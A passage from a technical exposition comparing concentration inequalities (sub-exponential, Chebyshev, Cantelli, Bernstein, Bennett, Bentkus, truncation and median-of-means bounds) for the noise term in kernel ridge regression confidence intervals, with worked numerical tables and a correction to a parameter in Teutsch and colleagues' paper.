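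Markov's inequality gives P[S ≥ t] ≤ exp(−λt + λ²N²/2), as in Hoeffding's argument. The best choice is again λ = t/N², but it is allowed only if t is smaller than N²/A. In that case the tail is Gaussian, exp(−t²/(2N²)). For larger t the learner has to stop at the edge of the allowed range, λ = 1/A, and gets

P[S ≥ t] ≤ exp(−t/A + N²/(2A²)).

Since t is at least N²/A here, the second term in the exponent cancels at most half of the first, so the probability is at most exp(−t/(2A)). Doubling both tails to include S ≤ −t and setting them equal to δ yields part (c) of Theorem A.1 of Teutsch and colleagues:

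|S| ≤ max{ √(2L)·ν‖h‖₂, 2L·α‖h‖∞ }.

The first branch is Hoeffding's bound with ν in place of m, and it describes many moderate noise values adding up. The second describes a single very large noise value at the measurement with the largest weight. It grows with L instead of √L, because an exponential tail falls more slowly than a Gaussian one. The exponential branch is the larger of the two when

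r > ν/(α√(2L)),

where r = ‖h‖∞/‖h‖₂ is the weight concentration. With n equal weights this means n < 2Lα²/ν². More measurements move the learner to the Gaussian branch, and a smaller δ moves it back.

For Laplace noise of scale b, E[exp(λε)] = 1/(1 − b²λ²), which satisfies the condition with ν = 2b and α = √2·b. The switch then comes at n = L, so at δ = 0.001 the Gaussian branch applies from eight measurements on. Bounded noise with a small variance is also sub-exponential, with ν = √2·τ and α = 2m/3, where τ is its standard deviation. This follows from the bound on E[exp(λε)] in the proof of Bernstein's inequality.

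The exponential branch can be improved at no cost. The simplification to exp(−t/(2A)) was convenient, but the learner can also set the original expression equal to δ/2. This gives

|S| ≤ L·A + N²/(2A)

whenever the exponential branch applies. The result is never larger than 2L·A and can be almost half as large.

### Squared Gaussian noise

Let Z be a standard normal variable. The variable Z² − 1 has mean zero and variance 2, and statisticians call it centred chi-squared noise (with one degree of freedom). Its exponential average has a closed form,

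E[exp(λ(Z² − 1))] = exp(−λ)/√(1 − 2λ) for λ < 1/2,

and is infinite from λ = 1/2 on. No variance proxy can cover an infinite value, so the noise is not sub-Gaussian. The lecture notes *Mathematics of Data Science* bound the expression by exp(2λ²) for |λ| < 1/4, which corresponds to ν = 2 and α = 4.

At δ = 0.001, L is 7.6 and √(2L) is 3.90, so the bound switches branches at r = 2/(4·3.90) = 0.128. With equal weights, the exponential branch applies up to 60 measurements and the Gaussian branch from 61 on. The table shows the widths for a plain average of n measurements. The last column gives the smallest symmetric width that holds with probability 99.9%, computed directly from the chi-squared distribution.

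| n | Maximum of the two branches | With the improved exponential branch | Formula for chi-squared noise | Smallest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.8 | 30.9 | 20.7 | 9.8 |
| 10 | 6.08 | 3.54 | 3.26 | 1.96 |
| 61 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.65 |
| 1,000 | 0.247 | 0.247 | 0.190 | 0.148 |

For a single measurement, the standard bound is six times as wide as necessary, partly because of the choice (ν, α) = (2, 4). With α = 4, the condition already holds for ν = 1.76, and a larger α allows a smaller ν, down to the true standard deviation of 1.41. The exponential branch doesn't matter when there are many measurements, so a learner that has many should choose a pair with small ν before seeing any data.

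The formula in the fourth column avoids the choice. It uses the inequality

ln E[exp(λ(Z² − 1))] ≤ λ²/(1 − 2λ) for 0 < λ < 1/2,

which is accurate for small λ and becomes infinite only where the true value does. For weights of either sign it leads to

|S| ≤ 2√L·‖h‖₂ + 2L·‖h‖∞.

This has the same form as Bernstein's bound, and its first part equals √(2L) times the true standard deviation of S.

Teutsch and colleagues use noise of this type in their experiments, multiplied by σ_M² with σ_M = 0.1. Scaling the noise scales both parameters by the same factor, so the textbook values are ν = 2σ_M² = 0.02 and α = 4σ_M² = 0.04. The paper gives the parameters as (4σ_M², 4σ_M²), where the first entry is ν². This makes ν = 2σ_M = 0.2, ten times the textbook value. The first entry should be 4σ_M⁴.

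For σ_M = 0.1 the printed value is too large and therefore safe. It would be unsafe for σ_M above about 1.14, because 2σ_M would then be smaller than the smallest ν that satisfies the condition with this α.

The larger value widens the bound by a factor that depends on the number of measurements. Overstating ν affects only the Gaussian branch, but here it also makes that branch the larger one from the first measurement on. At δ = 0.001, the width for a single measurement with weight 1 is 0.78 instead of 0.61. The ratio of the two widths then grows like √n until it reaches 10 at 61 measurements, and it stays there. In the example with 99 measurements at one input, the width is 0.078 instead of 0.0078. If the simulations used the printed value, the large advantage reported for the paper's sub-exponential bound could have been even larger.

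### Noise of known variance only

Now suppose that the learner knows only a limit τ² on the variance of each noise value. The variance of S is then at most V = τ²‖h‖₂². Markov's inequality, applied to the positive quantity S², gives

P[|S| ≥ t] = P[S² ≥ t²] ≤ V/t².

This is Chebyshev's inequality. Setting the right-hand side equal to δ yields part (d) of Theorem A.1:

|S| ≤ τ‖h‖₂/√δ.

The proof needs less than independence. It is enough that the noise values are uncorrelated, since their variances then add.

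The factor is 1/√δ instead of √(2L) because the learner can bound only the average of S², not the average of exp(λS). A bound on the average of S² gives a tail that falls like 1/t², so a failure probability 100 times smaller requires a bound ten times as wide. With a bound on the average of exp(λS), the learner can raise λ as t grows and obtain an exponentially falling tail. Finite variance doesn't guarantee such a bound, since E[exp(λε)] may be infinite for every λ other than zero. At the same width, moving from δ = 0.001 to δ = 0.0001 takes 30% more measurements with a sub-Gaussian bound and ten times as many with Chebyshev's.

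Averaging many independent values doesn't remove the problem. For any one noise distribution, the central limit theorem makes S nearly normal as n grows, but the learner doesn't know the distribution, and for every n there is one that makes Chebyshev's bound almost exact. For example, with n = 100 equal weights of 1/100, the noise could be zero except with probability 1/10,000, when it is +100τ or −100τ with equal chance. Its variance is τ². About 1% of data sets of this size contain a spike, and a single spike moves the average by τ, which is exactly Chebyshev's bound at δ = 0.01. With kernel ridge weights, therefore, no formula that uses only τ can be noticeably narrower than Chebyshev's.

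Knowing one more moment helps considerably. Suppose that E[ε⁴] ≤ κτ⁴ for a known κ of at least 3 (normal noise has κ = 3). When the learner multiplies out S⁴ and takes the average, every product that contains a noise value to the first power vanishes, because the mean is zero. The remaining terms satisfy

E[S⁴] ≤ τ⁴‖h‖₂⁴·(3 + (κ − 3)r²),

and Markov's inequality for S⁴ gives

|S| ≤ τ‖h‖₂·[(3 + (κ − 3)r²)/δ]^(1/4).

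Log-normal noise, whose moments are all finite, illustrates the gain. If its logarithm has a standard deviation of 1, κ is about 114, but with 99 equal weights, r² = 1/99 removes almost all of κ's influence. The table lists the factor that multiplies τ‖h‖₂ in each bound.

| δ | Exactly normal noise | Sub-Gaussian, variance proxy τ² | Fourth moment, κ = 114, n = 99 | Chebyshev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
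| 0.05 | 1.96 | 2.72 | 3.01 | 4.47 |
| 0.001 | 3.29 | 3.90 | 8.01 | 31.6 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 4.89 | 5.39 | 45.1 | 1,000 |

*Regularized least squares learning with heavy-tailed noise is minimax optimal* (2025) finds a related pattern for ordinary kernel ridge regression when the noise has finite higher moments. It bounds the error averaged over inputs, rather than the error at a single input. One term of the bound depends logarithmically on δ, and another depends on a power of 1/δ. For fixed δ, the logarithmic term dominates once n is large enough.

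A safety check needs only one side of the interval, since the danger is a prediction that is too high. For one side, Chebyshev's inequality has a sharper version, named after the statistician Francesco Paolo Cantelli. For any u ≥ 0, S ≥ t implies (S + u)² ≥ (t + u)², so

P[S ≥ t] ≤ (V + u²)/(t + u)².

The right-hand side is smallest at u = V/t, where it equals V/(V + t²). With probability at least 1 − δ, therefore,

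S ≤ τ‖h‖₂·√((1 − δ)/δ).

The improvement is small at the values of δ that matter for safety. At δ = 0.05 the factor falls from 4.47 to 4.36, and at δ = 0.001 the difference is 0.05%. A learner with sub-Gaussian noise gains more from needing only a one-sided bound, because it can replace ln(2/δ) with ln(1/δ), which narrows the bound by 10% at δ = 0.05.

The gain is small because a limit on the variance allows noise whose large values all lie on the same side. If the learner knows that the noise is symmetric about zero, each side accounts for half of the failures, and the one-sided factor is 1/√(2δ), or 3.16 at δ = 0.05. Cantelli's inequality does not help with two-sided intervals, because the sum of its two tail bounds exceeds Chebyshev's V/t² whenever t is larger than the standard deviation of S.

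### Truncating the measurements

The bounds so far use the kernel ridge prediction, which a single extreme reading can ruin. A different prediction can do better. Chowdhury and Gopalan (2019), in *Bayesian Optimization under Heavy-tailed Payoffs*, discard extreme readings before fitting. They motivate this with delays in data networks and price movements in finance. For 29 stock prices and 41 light sensors, they found that a statistical test rejected the normal distribution in favour of a heavy-tailed one.

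Their first method requires a known limit v on the second moment of the measurements, E[yᵢ²] ≤ v. The learner sets a level bᵢ for the i-th measurement,

bᵢ = √v·i^(1/4),

replaces yᵢ by zero if |yᵢ| > bᵢ, and computes the kernel ridge prediction from the resulting values ŷᵢ. The truncated values are bounded, so a Hoeffding-type argument applies to them, whatever the tails of the noise.

Truncation has a price, because the mean of ŷᵢ is no longer f(xᵢ). The difference is the average of the part that the learner removed, and since |y| > b implies |y| < y²/b,

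|E[ŷᵢ] − f(xᵢ)| = |E[yᵢ; |yᵢ| > bᵢ]| ≤ v/bᵢ,

where the middle expression averages yᵢ over the truncated cases only. Suppose f(x) = 4, the noise is normal with standard deviation 1, and the learner knows only that |f(x)| ≤ 5, so that it uses v = 25 + 1 = 26. The first level is then 5.1. The learner sets about one first reading in seven to zero, and the mean of the truncated reading is 3.24 instead of 4. The sixteenth level is 10.2, at which truncation practically never happens with such noise. The growing level makes the bias vanish over time, but it also lets larger spikes through.

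Proposition 3.5 of Teutsch and colleagues carries the method over to their split of the error. At a single input fixed in advance, the argument behind it goes as follows. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the weighted sum of the biases is at most ‖h‖₂ times the root of the sum of (v/bᵢ)², which is at most √2·bₙ‖h‖₂. The random part of each truncated value deviates from its mean by at most 2bₙ, and Hoeffding's inequality with this limit gives 2√(2L)·bₙ‖h‖₂. With the truncated prediction μ̂ in place of μ, the two parts together yield

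|f(x) − μ̂(x)| ≤ B·σ̃(x) + (2√(2L) + √2)·√v·n^(1/4)·‖h‖₂.

The width now depends on the failure probability only through √L. The factor 2 in front of √(2L) can be removed. A truncated value always lies in an interval of length 2bₙ, so the general form of Hoeffding's inequality gives √(2L)·bₙ‖h‖₂. The factor n^(1/4) is more serious. With equal weights, ‖h‖₂ shrinks like n^(−1/2), so the width shrinks only like n^(−1/4), and halving it takes 16 times as many measurements.

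The method still works when the learner knows only a bound v on E[|y|^(1+a)] for some a between 0 and 1. The variance may then be infinite, so Chebyshev's inequality does not apply. The level becomes v^(1/(1+a))·i^(1/(2(1+a))), and the width shrinks like n^(−a/(2(1+a))). For a = 1/2, halving the width takes 64 times as many measurements.

Chowdhury and Gopalan illustrate the benefit of truncation with a function between 0 and 1, and noise of +10 or −10 at one randomly chosen input and none elsewhere. After 10,000 rounds, a standard algorithm without truncation estimated the function poorly, while truncation at t^(1/4) in round t gave an almost exact estimate, with an interval that contained the function everywhere. The test suits the method unusually well, because every reading at the noisy input is at least 9 in absolute value and the truncation level stays below 9 until round 6,561. Truncation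 therefore removed all of those readings until then.

### Why truncation needs a limit on f

Truncation acts on the measurement yᵢ = f(xᵢ) + εᵢ, because the learner never observes the noise separately. A reading of 50 may be a noise spike or an accurate measurement of a function whose value is 50. If the learner cannot rule out the second case, it has no safe level at which to truncate.

The limit v expresses the same requirement. For noise with mean zero, E[y²] = f(x)² + E[ε²], so a limit τ² on the noise variance must come with a limit F on |f|, which gives v = F² + τ². Teutsch and colleagues give two larger values, 2F² + 2τ² and F² + τ² + 2F·E[|ε|]. Neither increase is necessary, because the paper assumes the noise has mean zero.

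The paper counts the limit on f as additional knowledge, but when k(x, x) = 1 the norm bound already gives |f(x)| ≤ B. The problem is that the truncated bound is wide. In the chi-squared experiment the noise has a standard deviation of 0.014, while the paper uses |f| < 2 and sets √v to 2.01. The width is proportional to √v, which is about 140 times the noise's standard deviation. The norm bound in that experiment, B = 1, already implies |f| ≤ 1, which would have halved √v.

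Truncation at a better place removes the factor n^(1/4). In their second method, Chowdhury and Gopalan approximate the kernel by a finite number of features and truncate the product of each measurement with its weight in each feature direction. If the variance is finite, the truncation level no longer grows with the number of measurements. For a bound at one fixed input, the learner can apply the same idea directly to the products hᵢ(x)yᵢ and set each of them to zero if it exceeds

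c = 1.5·√(v/L)·‖h‖₂

in absolute size. The products that remain are at most c, and their variances add up to at most v‖h‖₂². Bernstein's inequality limits their random part to 2√(Lv)·‖h‖₂, and the bias is at most v‖h‖₂²/c, or (2/3)·√(Lv)·‖h‖₂. Together the two parts add

(8/3)·√(Lv)·‖h‖₂

to the exploration term. This is 1.9 times the sub-Gaussian bound with variance proxy v. Compared with Chebyshev's bound it has √L in place of 1/√δ, but √v in place of τ. At δ = 0.05 it is always the wider of the two. At δ = 0.001 it is narrower if F is less than about 4.2τ, and at δ = 10⁻⁶ if F is less than about 98τ.

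Heavy-tailed noise also affects how well a learner can search for the best input. Chowdhury and Gopalan measure this by regret, the total shortfall compared with choosing the best input in every round. For Matérn kernels, which allow rougher functions than the squared exponential kernel, their proof that the average regret per round approaches zero works only when the function is smooth enough for its dimension and noise. *Improved Regret Bounds for Linear Bandits with Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2025) removes this restriction with a new estimator that works for both linear functions and kernels.

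### The median of several predictions

An older remedy for spikes needs no limit on f. To estimate a mean, the learner divides the measurements into k groups of equal size, averages each group and takes the median of the k averages. A spike spoils only its own group's average, so the median stays near the true mean as long as more than half of the averages do. The survey *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (2019) recommends k = 8L, rounded up, which means 61 groups at δ = 0.001. The estimate then has sub-Gaussian accuracy for every distribution with finite variance. One drawback the survey mentions is that the estimate depends on δ, so intervals at two confidence levels come with two different estimates.

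For regression, *On deviation probabilities in non-parametric regression with heavy-tailed noise* (2023) applies the idea to predictions that average the measurements near x. The paper assumes the noise has finite variance and f is Lipschitz, meaning its slope is bounded. It proves a lower bound on the failure probability of any method and shows that medians of local averages attain it. Its kernel estimates are local averages rather than kernel ridge regression. Chowdhury and Gopalan suggest a median-of-means estimate in feature space as future work, and Teutsch and colleagues leave such estimates out of their paper.

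A pointwise version for kernel ridge regression follows from the error split. The learner divides the data into k groups without looking at the measured values and computes a separate kernel ridge prediction from each, with its own weights hⱼ(x) and its own σ̃ⱼ(x). In each group, Chebyshev's inequality with failure probability 1/4 limits the noise term to 2τ‖hⱼ‖₂. The median of the predictions can be further from f(x) than the largest of the values

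B·σ̃ⱼ(x) + 2τ‖hⱼ(x)‖₂

only if at least half of the groups exceed their limits. Hoeffding's inequality, applied to the number of such groups, shows that this happens with probability at most exp(−k/8), which is δ/2 for k = 8L.

Suppose the learner measures one input 6,100 times, with B = 5, τ = 1, ρ = 1 and δ = 0.001. Each of the 61 groups contains 100 measurements, and the full width is 0.25. Chebyshev's bound on all the data gives 0.41, and truncating the products gives 0.48 with v = 26. Truncating the readings gives 5.3, which is wider than the limit of 5 that the learner knew before measuring.

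The median is more robust, but its exploration term is larger because each prediction uses only one group of measurements. This hardly matters in the example, where every group contains 100 measurements of the same input. If the 6,100 measurements were spread over 6,100 different settings, each group would cover only 100 of them, and B·σ̃ⱼ(x) could be much larger than B·σ̃(x) for the whole data set.

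## Which bound is tightest, and when?

The bounds on the noise term use different quantities, but dividing each by m‖h‖₂ makes them comparable. The normalized bounds depend on the variance ratio s = τ/m, the weight concentration r = ‖h‖∞/‖h‖₂, the failure probability δ (through L = ln(2/δ)) and, for the worst case, the ratio ‖h‖₁/‖h‖₂. This last ratio is √n for n equal weights and 1 when the prediction uses only one measurement. It is at least 1/r because ‖h‖₂² ≤ ‖h‖∞·‖h‖₁.

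The table lists the four bounds for noise with a limit m and their values in four cases. The columns with r = 0.1 are for 100 equal weights.

| Bound | Width divided by m‖h‖₂ | s = 0.2, r = 0.1, δ = 0.001 | s = 0.2, r = 1, δ = 0.001 | s = 0.2, r = 1, δ = 0.05 | s = 1, r = 0.1, δ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | ‖h‖₁/‖h‖₂ | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 10 |
| Hoeffding | √(2L) | 3.90 | 3.90 | 2.72 | 3.90 |
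| Bernstein, exact root | Lr/3 + √((Lr/3)² + 2Ls²) | 1.07 | 5.18 | 2.57 | 4.16 |
| Chebyshev | s/√δ | 6.32 | 6.32 | 0.89 | 31.6 |

Each bound is the smallest in one of the four cases. Bernstein's bound is by far the smallest when there are 100 equal weights and the noise usually stays far below its limit. The noise term is then nearly normal with a standard deviation of 0.2 in these units, and only Bernstein's bound both uses this small standard deviation and depends logarithmically on δ.

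When one measurement determines the prediction, the noise term is that measurement's noise times its weight, so it cannot exceed m‖h‖₂. Hoeffding's bound of 3.90 is then almost four times this limit, and Bernstein's is even larger.

Chebyshev's bound can be tighter than the noise limit if δ is not too small. At s = 0.2 the variance is 0.04m². Noise that reached 0.89m in 5% of readings would account for all of this variance, so noise can exceed 0.89m in at most 5% of readings. At δ = 0.001 the bound is 6.32m, which is looser than the noise limit.

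In the last column the noise is always +m or −m. Knowing the variance doesn't help here, and Bernstein's formula still allows for rare large values, which this noise doesn't produce.

The best formula can change from one input to the next within the same fit. Suppose that m = 1, ρ = 1, s = 0.2 and δ = 0.001, and that the learner has taken 99 measurements at one input and a single measurement far away, where the kernel value between the two inputs is practically zero. At the first input r is about 0.1, and Bernstein's bound on the noise term is 0.107. At the distant input one weight of 0.5 decides everything, and the worst case of 0.5 is the smallest bound. (Chebyshev's would be 3.2.)

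### Where one bound overtakes another

For equal weights, r = 1/√n, so the number of measurements n determines the ranking once s and δ are fixed. The next table shows which of the four bounds is smallest.

| s | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | Chebyshev up to about 1,900 measurements, then Bernstein | Chebyshev up to 66, then Bernstein |
| 0.2 | Chebyshev up to 18, then Bernstein | Worst case up to 5, then Bernstein |
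| 0.58 (uniform noise) | Worst case up to 4, then Bernstein | Worst case up to 10, then Bernstein |
| 0.9 | Worst case up to 7, Hoeffding up to 22, then Bernstein | Worst case up to 15, Hoeffding up to 46, then Bernstein |
| 1 | Worst case up to 7, then Hoeffding | Worst case up to 15, then Hoeffding |

A variance ratio of 0.02 describes, for example, a sensor whose readings are exact except for one spike of size m in 2,500.

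Three simple conditions lie behind the table. The worst case is smaller than Hoeffding's bound when ‖h‖₁/‖h‖₂ is below √(2L), which requires r to be at least 0.37 at δ = 0.05 and 0.26 at δ = 0.001. Chebyshev's bound is smaller than Hoeffding's when

s < √(2δL),

which is 0.61 at δ = 0.05 and 0.12 at δ = 0.001. Inserting Chebyshev's width into the quadratic equation behind Bernstein's bound shows that Chebyshev's is the smaller of those two when

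s < (2/3)·L·r·√δ/(1 − 2Lδ).

The right-hand side is 0.87r at δ = 0.05 and 0.16r at δ = 0.001, so lowering δ removes Chebyshev's bound from most of the table. Covering many inputs at once has the same effect, because it works like a much smaller δ.

Hoeffding's bound is the smallest only when s is close to 1 or when the learner knows nothing about the variance and so has to assume s = 1. Bernstein's inequality has no advantage at s = 1. *What Are the Odds?* (2024), a paper on checking the properties of random systems by simulation, finds that Bennett's inequality, which is sharper than Bernstein's, has the same limitation. With the largest variance that the limits allow, Bennett's inequality gives a narrower interval than Hoeffding's only if δ is about 0.69 or more.

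The sub-exponential form, which also covers bounded noise, equals max{2√L·s, (4/3)Lr} in the units of the table. It equals Bernstein's exact root when s = (2/3)√L·r and is larger otherwise.

For unbounded noise, the choice is between the sub-exponential bound and Chebyshev's inequality. For centred chi-squared noise, again averaged over n measurements at δ = 0.05, Chebyshev's width is 6.32/√n. The exponential branch with the textbook parameters (2, 4) gives 29.5/n, which is larger for up to 21 measurements. Chebyshev's advantage here comes more from loose constants in the exponential branch than from the noise. Its bound is smaller than the improved exponential branch only up to nine measurements, and smaller than the special formula for chi-squared noise only up to eight.

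At δ = 0.001, the improved branch is smaller than Chebyshev's bound even for a single measurement. None of these bounds is tight for small n. With ten measurements at δ = 0.05, Chebyshev's bound, the improved branch and the special formula all give a width of about 2, while 0.84 would be enough.

### The price of estimating the variance

The table assumes that the learner knows τ. If it has to estimate τ from the data, Bernstein's advantage starts much later. For an average of n values between 0 and 1, the usual empirical Bernstein bound replaces the true variance with the sample variance and adds 7L/(3(n − 1)). *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) points out that whenever this extra term alone exceeds Hoeffding's width √(L/(2n)), the empirical bound is larger whatever the variance. The condition holds for up to 42 values at δ = 0.05 and up to 84 at δ = 0.001. With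 a sample standard deviation of 0.1, which corresponds to s = 0.2, the empirical bound becomes smaller than Hoeffding's at 65 values for δ = 0.05, whereas a learner who knows the variance benefits from the first measurement onward.

*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares the bounds numerically at larger sample sizes. With 5,000 samples and a standard deviation of 0.3 times the upper limit of the loss, Bernstein's bound was about 44% smaller than Hoeffding's. In one setting, the empirical Bernstein bound was 0.088, compared with 0.059 for Hoeffding's bound and 0.057 for Bernstein's with known variance. By 10,000 samples, the empirical bound was competitive at every variance tested.

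In kernel regression, the learner sees only the measurements, not the noise values, but it can estimate τ² by measuring repeatedly at one input. Half the squared difference between two such measurements has mean τ², because the true value cancels. The learner must still turn the average of these half squared differences into an upper bound on τ, and the probability that this bound fails counts toward δ.

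### How far the bounds are from the truth

For 100 equally weighted values of uniform noise at δ = 0.001 (s = 1/√3, r = 0.1), the sum is almost exactly normal, and the smallest width that holds with probability 99.9% is about 1.89 in units of m‖h‖₂. The bound with uniform noise's exact variance proxy, m²/3, gives 2.25, Bernstein's gives 2.52 and Hoeffding's gives 3.90. A learner therefore needs about four times as many measurements with Hoeffding's bound as with the smallest valid width, and about 1.4 times as many with the exact-proxy bound.

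Most of the excess in Hoeffding's bound comes from using m instead of the standard deviation. The excess that remains with the exact proxy arises because all the exponential bounds apply Markov's inequality to exp(λS) (the Chernoff or Cramér–Chernoff technique). This reproduces the exponent of the normal tail but not the factor in front of it. Kuchibhotla and Zheng (2020), in *Near-Optimal Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Variables*, give the missing factor as √(2π(z² + 1)) for a deviation of z standard deviations. At z = 3.9 it is about ten, so an interval with a nominal failure probability of 0.001 fails about once in 10,000 data sets if the noise term is normal.

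The simplest way to tighten Hoeffding's formula is to replace m by τ, as the exact proxy does for uniform noise, but this is valid only for strictly sub-Gaussian noise. *On strict sub-Gaussianity, optimal proxy variance and symmetry for bounded random variables* shows that for such noise the average of ε³ must be zero and the average of ε⁴ must be at most 3τ⁴. Symmetric triangular noise is strictly sub-Gaussian, but symmetry alone does not guarantee this. For noise that takes the values −m, 0 and m, with the two outer values equally likely, Atouani and colleagues prove that it is strictly sub-Gaussian exactly when it is non-zero with probability at least 1/3. If it is non-zero less often, the learner has to use a larger proxy or Bernstein's inequality.

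### Sharper inequalities

The exact root of Bernstein's inequality contains slack that the learner can remove for free. Its proof used λ = t/(V + Mt/3), where V = τ²‖h‖₂² and M = m‖h‖∞. This is a convenient choice but not the best one. Let q = √(2L/V) and choose λ = q/(1 + Mq/3) instead. At t = √(2LV) + LM/3 the exponent is then exactly −L, so with probability at least 1 − δ

|S| ≤ √(2L)·τ‖h‖₂ + (L/3)·m‖h‖∞.

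This is the simplified form of Teutsch and colleagues with 1/3 in place of 2/3, and it is never larger than the exact root. At s = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, it becomes tighter than Chebyshev's bound at 13 equal measurements instead of 19.

Bennett's inequality works with a more accurate bound on E[exp(λS)]. *One-Bit Estimators via the Balanced Fast Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transform* (2026) states it for any sum of independent, mean-zero terms with a common upper limit and a limit on the total variance. In the notation used here it reads

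P[S ≥ t] ≤ exp( −(V/M²)·b(Mt/V) ), where b(u) = (1 + u)·ln(1 + u) − u.

No simple formula solves this for t, so the width has to be found numerically. *Randomization Inference with Concentration Inequalities* (2026) gives both an explicit Bernstein bound and a tighter but implicit Bennett bound for weighted sums. The improvement over Bernstein's bound is largest when the prediction depends mostly on a few measurements. For a single measurement with s = 0.2 and δ = 0.001, Bennett's bound is 2.39 and the exact root of Bernstein's is 5.18, but both are larger than the worst case of 1.

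One can also compute the best bound that the Chernoff technique allows. Among all noise with upper limit m and standard deviation τ, one distribution makes the average of exp(λε) largest for every positive λ. With s = τ/m, it takes the value m with probability s²/(1 + s²) and −s²m otherwise. Using this distribution in the Chernoff bound and minimising over λ numerically gives a bound at least as small as Hoeffding's, Bernstein's and Bennett's.

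Vidmantas Bentkus went beyond the Chernoff technique by replacing the exponential function. Markov's inequality works with any function that is at least 1 when S ≥ t and never negative. The exponential function grows much faster than necessary, while a squared positive part grows more slowly and still yields a computable bound:

P[S ≥ t] ≤ min over c < t of E[(S − c)₊²]/(t − c)².

Here (S − c)₊ is S − c if that is positive and zero otherwise. The two-point noise is again the worst case, so for equal weights the right-hand side involves only a binomial distribution. Kuchibhotla and Zheng give a piecewise formula for it. For small deviations, the formula is Cantelli's inequality. Once the allowed probability falls below the chance that all noise values reach the limit together, the bound is the largest possible deviation. In between, the bound is at least as small as the best Chernoff bound.

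The paper also states that Bentkus's bound on the tail probability is at most e²/2 ≈ 3.7 times the true probability at every value that a sum of two-point noise can take. For the best Chernoff bound, this ratio can grow without limit.

For 100 equal weights and δ = 0.001, the widths in units of m‖h‖₂ are as follows. Each side of the interval gets δ/2.

| Inequality | s = 0.2 | s = 0.58 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
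| Hoeffding | 3.90 | 3.90 | 3.90 |
| Bernstein, exact root | 1.07 | 2.52 | 4.16 |
| Bernstein, best λ | 1.03 | 2.50 | 4.15 |
| Bennett | 1.00 | 2.49 | 4.14 |
| Best Chernoff bound | 0.99 | 2.39 | 3.85 |
| Bentkus | 0.90 | 2.21 | 3.60 |

Bentkus's bound uses only the noise's limit and variance, but at s = 0.58 it is slightly smaller than the 2.25 that the exact variance proxy gives for uniform noise. At s = 0.2, no bound that uses only these two numbers can be below about 0.74, because the two-point noise exceeds any smaller value too often.

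Bentkus's inequality also applies when the kernel weights are unequal. The theorem allows a different standard deviation for each term but requires a common upper limit, so the learner can use τ|hᵢ| for the standard deviations and m‖h‖∞ for the limit. The sum of the two-point variables is then no longer binomial, and the learner must compute its distribution numerically for every input x. Bernstein's bound with the better λ takes one line of code but is 15% wider at s = 0.2.

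### What published comparisons found

Kuchibhotla and Zheng tested the inequalities on noise that takes the value 0.75 with probability 1/4 and −0.25 otherwise, with up to 3,000 measurements and an allowed failure probability of 5%. All three bounds were conservative. On average, Hoeffding's failed in 0.2% of cases, Bernstein's in 0.6%, and Bentkus's, the least conservative, in 1.4%.

They then built intervals that hold at all sample sizes at once and estimated the variance from the data. In a task where the learner stops as soon as it knows an average to within 10%, it needed 66% to 86% as many samples with these intervals as with the next best method. Finding the best of several options by repeated trials took 52% to 61% as many samples as with a Hoeffding-based method. Both tasks estimate plain averages, so the width of the noise term determines how many samples the learner needs. In kernel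 regression, the exploration term stays the same whichever inequality the learner uses, so the saving will often be smaller.

*A new tail bound for the sum of bounded independent random variables* (Loper and Regier, 2025) also optimises a Chernoff bound numerically. It allows terms with intervals of different lengths, as unequal weights produce, and reduces the search for the worst noise to a convex problem in two variables. In simulations with 200 terms, its limits on the tail probability were often orders of magnitude smaller than Hoeffding's, but the mean of the sum was at 80%, 90% or 95% of its largest possible value. Noise with limits −m and m has its mean in the middle of its interval, where Hoeffding's bound is nearly the best this technique can give. For equal weights, the table above shows 3.85 against 3.90. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) makes the same observation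 about classification errors, for which Hoeffding's inequality is sharp only if an error is as likely as a correct answer.

When the noise limits are asymmetric, the best Chernoff bound can be much tighter than Hoeffding's general form. Suppose a sensor can read up to 0.9 too high but at most 0.1 too low, with a mean error of zero. The noise variance is then at most 0.9·0.1 = 0.09, so the standard deviation is at most 0.3. With 100 equal positive weights at δ = 0.001, Hoeffding's general form limits the noise term to 1.95‖h‖₂ on either side, while the best Chernoff bound gives 1.35‖h‖₂ above and 0.92‖h‖₂ below. For equal intervals, the Chernoff bound has a closed form, which Hoeffding published in the same 1963 paper. Loper and Regier describe it as less well known.

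### Randomised and optimal bounds

Markov's inequality has a randomised version that recovers some of the slack. If X is never negative and U is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1, then P[X ≥ Uc] is at most E[X]/c. The ordinary inequality is the case U = 1. Applied to Hoeffding's argument, it replaces the factor √(2L) by

√(2L) + ln(U)/√(2L).

Since ln(U) averages −1, the factor falls on average from 3.90 to 3.64 at δ = 0.001 and from 2.72 to 2.35 at δ = 0.05. *Derandomizing Simultaneous Confidence Regions for Band-Limited Functions* (Csáji and Horváth, 2025) uses the randomised inequality to bound a function's norm from data. In 100 noise-free trials at 10% risk, the randomised inequality gave tighter limits than the ordinary Hoeffding bound with 50 samples, but an empirical Bernstein bound was better with 500.

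The random number U is a drawback for safety decisions because the promised failure probability holds only on average over U, not for each value of U. One draw in a thousand gives U ≤ 0.001, which lowers the factor at δ = 0.001 to 2.13 or less. Normal noise with variance proxy m² exceeds that limit about 3% of the time. The learner must also use the first draw, because redrawing until the interval is narrow enough voids the guarantee.

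Other methods use the readings themselves to tighten the interval. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) compares several such intervals for plain averages. The paper's own interval took less than half a second to compute for 300 uniform readings, while another method took more than 11 minutes. In *Towards Automated Confidence Bound Provers and Searchers*, Phan and Learned-Miller (2026) look for the best possible bound under a fixed rule that ranks data sets, such as the sample average. For the data at hand, they search for the distribution with the smallest mean under which a data set ranked at least as high occurs with probability above δ. That smallest mean is a valid lower limit, and no valid limit that follows the same ranking can be higher. Hoeffding's lower limit follows the ranking by sample average, so the optimal limit for that ranking is always at least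 as high.

The optimum is hard to compute exactly, so Phan and Learned-Miller approximate it from below with a mixed-integer linear program, a linear optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Their program covers independent readings from one distribution between 0 and 1. A learner that measures a single input many times could use it after rescaling the readings, provided it knows limits for them. Predictions at other inputs combine readings with different means, which their setting does not include.

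## What does it cost to make the bound hold at every input and time?

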